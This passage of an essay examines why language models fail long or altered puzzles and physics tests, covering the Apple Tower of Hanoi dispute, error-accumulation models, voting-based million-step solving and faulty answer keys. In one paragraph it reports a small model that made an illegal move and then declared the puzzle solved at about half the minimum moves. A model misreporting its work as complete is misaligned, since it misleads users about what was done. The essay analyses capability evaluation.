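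Few studies give people and models the same altered problems. The medical test by Kim, Podlasek and colleagues did, but it had no unaltered versions for comparison, so it couldn't measure how much habit lowered the doctors' or the models' scores. Crooks and McNeil excluded 16 students who had already heard of the water jar problem. Testers of language models can seldom rule out earlier exposure in this way, because they rarely know what was in a model's training data.

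### *The Illusion of Thinking*

In June 2025, researchers at Apple published *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh et al., 2025), the most widely disputed test of this kind. They gave reasoning models four puzzles that can be made longer without changing the rules. One was the Tower of Hanoi, which takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves with *n* disks. Another was River Crossing, in which actors and their agents cross a river in a small boat, and no actor may be with another actor's agent unless their own agent is present. The models had to list every move, and a program checked the list.

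Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini solved short versions of the puzzles, did worse on longer ones, and eventually failed every time. On the Tower of Hanoi, their performance began to collapse at seven or eight disks, which take 127 and 255 moves. Near that point, the models began to write less reasoning, although they were well below their length limit. Giving them the solution procedure didn't help. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that the models' reasoning does not generalise beyond a certain complexity.

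*The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025), a reply to Shojaee and colleagues written largely by Claude Opus, pointed out that some of their River Crossing puzzles were impossible. Six or more pairs can't cross in a boat that holds three people, so no answer could earn credit. Shojaee and colleagues later dropped these puzzles, but added that most models had already failed the three-pair puzzle, which takes only 11 moves.

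Lawsen also argued that long solutions would not fit within the models' output limits. At about ten tokens per move, a 64,000-token limit has room for the solution to 12 disks (4,095 moves) but not 13. The objection is fair for the largest puzzles, and the revised paper omits those with more than 12 disks. But a solution for eight disks needs only about 2,550 tokens, and Lawsen acknowledges that the collapse came well before the limit.

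The models may instead have chosen to stop early. One wrote that the pattern continued and that it would stop there to avoid making the answer too long. Goedecke found complaints of tedium in DeepSeek-R1's reasoning even on smaller puzzles. Choosing to stop could explain an unfinished list, but not an illegal move partway through. On eight disks, the first illegal move typically came at around move 40. In *BeyondBench* (2025), a small Qwen model with seven disks made an illegal move at step 23, continued, and reported the puzzle solved after 63 moves, about half the minimum needed.

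Lawsen then asked several models for a short program to solve the puzzle with 15 disks. In a small number of trials, nearly all of them succeeded. This shows that they could produce the method, but the program is a standard textbook example, so they may have memorised it. Apple's test also required them to carry out each step themselves. *A Knockout Blow for LLMs*, a Communications of the ACM article that sides with Apple, concedes that many people also make mistakes with eight disks.

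### Why long puzzles go wrong

If long answers were the problem, splitting up the task should help. Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, asked Gemini 2.5 Pro for only a few moves at a time, but it still failed consistently with about eight disks or more. When two copies of the model took turns, they usually made legal moves but went back and forth endlessly.

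The same model did well on River Crossing. It easily solved the version with a two-person boat, so the failures Apple found there don't apply to reasoning models in general. It also solved the puzzle with 100 pairs and a four-person boat. This takes 197 crossings but very little planning, because two pairs can cross and one pair can return, over and over, without ever separating an actor from their agent. Still, the model got nearly 200 moves right in a row, so the length of the solution alone can't explain its failures on the Tower of Hanoi.

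Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, suggest that small errors build up. At each step of a repetitive task, the model should use only a few tokens from the text so far, but it also gives a little weight to irrelevant ones. The resulting error grows with the length of the task until it is large enough to produce a wrong token. Their formula for accuracy has two adjustable numbers: *r*, which reflects the rate of noise, and *q*, the number of directions an error can take. If *q* is 2, the formula becomes

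accuracy = 1 − e^(−1/(*rc*²))

where *c* is the length of the task. The table compares this with a constant chance of error at every step. I​t uses an invented noise rate of 1 in 10,000 and sets the constant chance so that the two columns agree at 100 steps.

| Steps | Accuracy if errors build up | Accuracy if the chance of error is constant |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 98% | 80% |
| 100 | 63% | 63% |
| 200 | 22% | 40% |
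| 400 | 6% | 16% |

When errors build up, accuracy stays high and then falls steeply, even though the model works the same way throughout. So a sudden collapse in accuracy doesn't show that the model has reached a point where it can no longer reason.

Raju and Netrapalli tested this on three models from 2025, including DeepSeek-R1. They supplied a simple rule for each move of a ten-disk Tower of Hanoi and labelled the disks in random order so that a memorised solution wouldn't help. Accuracy fell with length much as the formula predicts. Other explanations might fit the same curve, but Raju and Netrapalli also tried to remove the supposed cause. They had Gemini 2.5 Flash label each digit with its place before multiplying, and it then did better than the stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro without labels. The labels make it easier to find the right digit but don't do the multiplication, so this excuse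 passes the test.

Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) solved the puzzle with 20 disks in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, making all 1,048,575 moves correctly. They used GPT-4.1-mini, a small model that doesn't reason at length. Each request gave the model the strategy and the current position. The model had to return the next move and the resulting position, which went into the next request. For each move, the system collected answers until one was three votes ahead, discarding any that were too long or badly formatted.

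Suppose a single answer is wrong once in 1,000 times, errors are independent, and all the wrong answers agree with one another. The chance that the wrong answer wins the vote is then

0.001³ / (0.999³ + 0.001³)

or about one in a billion, so all the moves would be right in about 99.9% of attempts. Without voting, the chance of getting through a million moves would be practically zero.

The system's success shows that GPT-4.1-mini could apply the strategy to one position at a time. The researchers supplied the strategy and divided the task into single moves, and voting removed the model's errors, so the result doesn't show that the model could have solved the puzzle alone. The failure of the models Apple tested is best described as an inability to carry out a method reliably over hundreds of moves without help, which is a much narrower limitation than an inability to reason.

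### Wrong answer keys in physics

In the Apple dispute, critics found the impossible puzzles quickly because anyone can check the rules. Errors in advanced physics questions are harder to find. For *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026), Ansari, Sun and colleagues had physicists examine six widely used sets of questions with definite answers. Of 308 apparent errors, they attributed 194 to faulty questions or answer keys, 95 to the marking, and 19 to the model.

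In one case, a model gave the tension in a rope as *P*/(3√6), where *P* is the weight of a ball. The answer key had √6*P*/18, which is the same quantity, but the automatic marker gave no credit. Another question asked for an energy without specifying which of two common conventions to use, whose answers differ by a factor of four.

The next table shows GPT-5.6 Sol's scores on three sets of questions written by experts. "Average" is the share of all attempts that were correct, and "best of four" is the share of questions it got right at least once in four attempts.

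| Question set | Average before correction | Average after correction | Best of four after correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| HLE-Physics | 47.3% | 78.7% | 91.4% |
| CMT-Benchmark | 61.0% | 87.2% | 98.0% |
| CritPt | 32.3% | 87.5% | 94.4% |

On HLE-Physics, the model averaged about 96 right answers out of 202 before the audit and 91 out of 116 afterwards. The percentage rose because 86 questions were removed, so the increase depends on the experts being right that those questions were faulty. The experts also looked only at HLE-Physics questions the model had apparently failed on every attempt, so they would not have found wrong answers that a faulty key had marked as correct.

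On CritPt, most of the increase came from the change in marking. The model scored 82.6% on the 56 questions the experts audited when they marked its answers against their own solutions, before repairing any questions. They didn't have the official solutions, so they couldn't check exactly where the two sets of marks disagreed. Even so, the original scores were poor evidence that the model couldn't do physics.

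Ansari and colleagues say that a model's average score reflects its reliability better than its best of four attempts does. A model with a 60% chance of solving each question would average 60%, but would solve 97% of questions at least once in four attempts. The 97% is closer to what the model can do, although a user who asks only once gets something closer to the 60%. The best of four can also exaggerate competence, because someone who guesses at random on a yes-or-no question will be right at least once in four attempts 94% of the time.

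The faulty tests made errors that look like habit seem much more common than they were, but correcting the tests didn't remove all of them. One question asked for the sum of three numbers called symmetry factors. On all four attempts, GPT-5.6 Sol correctly found 48, 16 and 128, but then added their reciprocals, 1/48, 1/16 and 1/128. Physicists normally use the reciprocals, so the model seems to have answered the usual question. In another case, it used the one wavelength that the question explicitly excluded.

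### New proofs and unfamiliar puzzles

Successes on new problems are more direct evidence of how wide a model's niche is. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model that solve or make progress on 372 mathematical problems. *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (Retraction Watch, October 2026) reports that OpenAI withdrew three of them because of a sign error. OpenAI also released a proof, including a version that a computer can check, of the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns how hard it is to find even approximate solutions to many problems. *The Mathocalypse* (Scott Aaronson, October 2026) quotes the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, as saying that the proof invents a completely new construction.

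A model can't copy a proof that nobody has written, so these results rule out memorised answers, though the model may still have combined familiar methods in new ways. Smith argued that a finite mechanism with a few basic steps can combine them into an enormous number of sequences. But a system that can combine known steps into proofs that specialists had failed to find can handle a much wider range of problems than a look-up table.

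Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *New Math from OpenAI* (October 2026) that the model attempted about 4,000 problems, so it made progress on roughly 9% of them. The other 91% don't count heavily against it, since people hadn't solved those problems either. Ansari and colleagues found a more informative contrast when they tried similar systems on several open problems in theoretical physics, where the systems made much less progress than in mathematics and fully solved none. The physics problems may have been harder, but models are also easier to train on mathematics because a computer can check formal proofs.

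ARC-AGI-3 consists of interactive puzzles whose rules and goals the solver has to discover by acting. In *ARC-AGI-3* (March 2026), the ARC Prize Foundation reported that people could solve all of the puzzles, while leading models scored under 1%. By November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had scored 70.3% with the standard setup and 100% with one adapted for OpenAI's models, according to ARC Prize figures in Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (November 2026). His *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (November 2026) gives Claude Fable 5.2's score with the standard setup as 79%.

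Astra scored 100% with the adapted setup, 30 points more than with the standard one, so the standard setup must have hidden some of what the model could do with the right support. How much credit the model deserves for the 100% depends on the adaptation. Letting a model keep better notes removes an obstacle, but telling it how to explore supplies part of the ability the test is meant to measure.

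### A wider niche, or less need of one?

One explanation for this progress is that developers have trained models on many more kinds of tasks, so fewer tests now fall outside the range where their skills work. Another is that models have become better at working out what an unfamiliar task requires. Either could explain higher scores on existing tests, but only the second gives a reason to expect better results on tasks unlike those in training.

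| Situation | If the niche is wider | If models depend less on it |
|---|---|---|
| First attempt at a new kind of task | Low scores that rise after training on similar tasks | High scores from the start |
| Tasks become less familiar but no harder for people | Performance still drops sharply, but further out | Performance declines gently |
| Training on one new kind of task | Helps mainly with similar tasks | Helps with many other tasks too |

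ARC-AGI-3's first results fit the wider-niche explanation, because models that were already good at mathematics and programming scored almost nothing on puzzles that people could solve. The later scores fit either explanation, since developers may have trained models on similar puzzles between March and November, or the newer models may have been better at learning unfamiliar rules. The gap between mathematics and physics also supports a wider niche, as does Humanity's First Exam, where leading models still gave unreliable answers to some easy questions. But SpaceAct's models handled an added rule in the Tower of Hanoi, which is some evidence of flexibility, at least on a small puzzle.

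Newer models may have a wider niche and also depend less on familiar tasks, but these changes are hard to tell apart because a model with a wide enough niche will rarely be given a task outside it. To separate them, testers would need a new kind of task that is easy for people and was written after the models' training had ended. They could give it to the models of March and November 2026 with the same setup and no further training. If only the niche had widened, both groups should do badly. If the newer models depended less on familiar tasks, they should do much better than the older ones on their first attempt.
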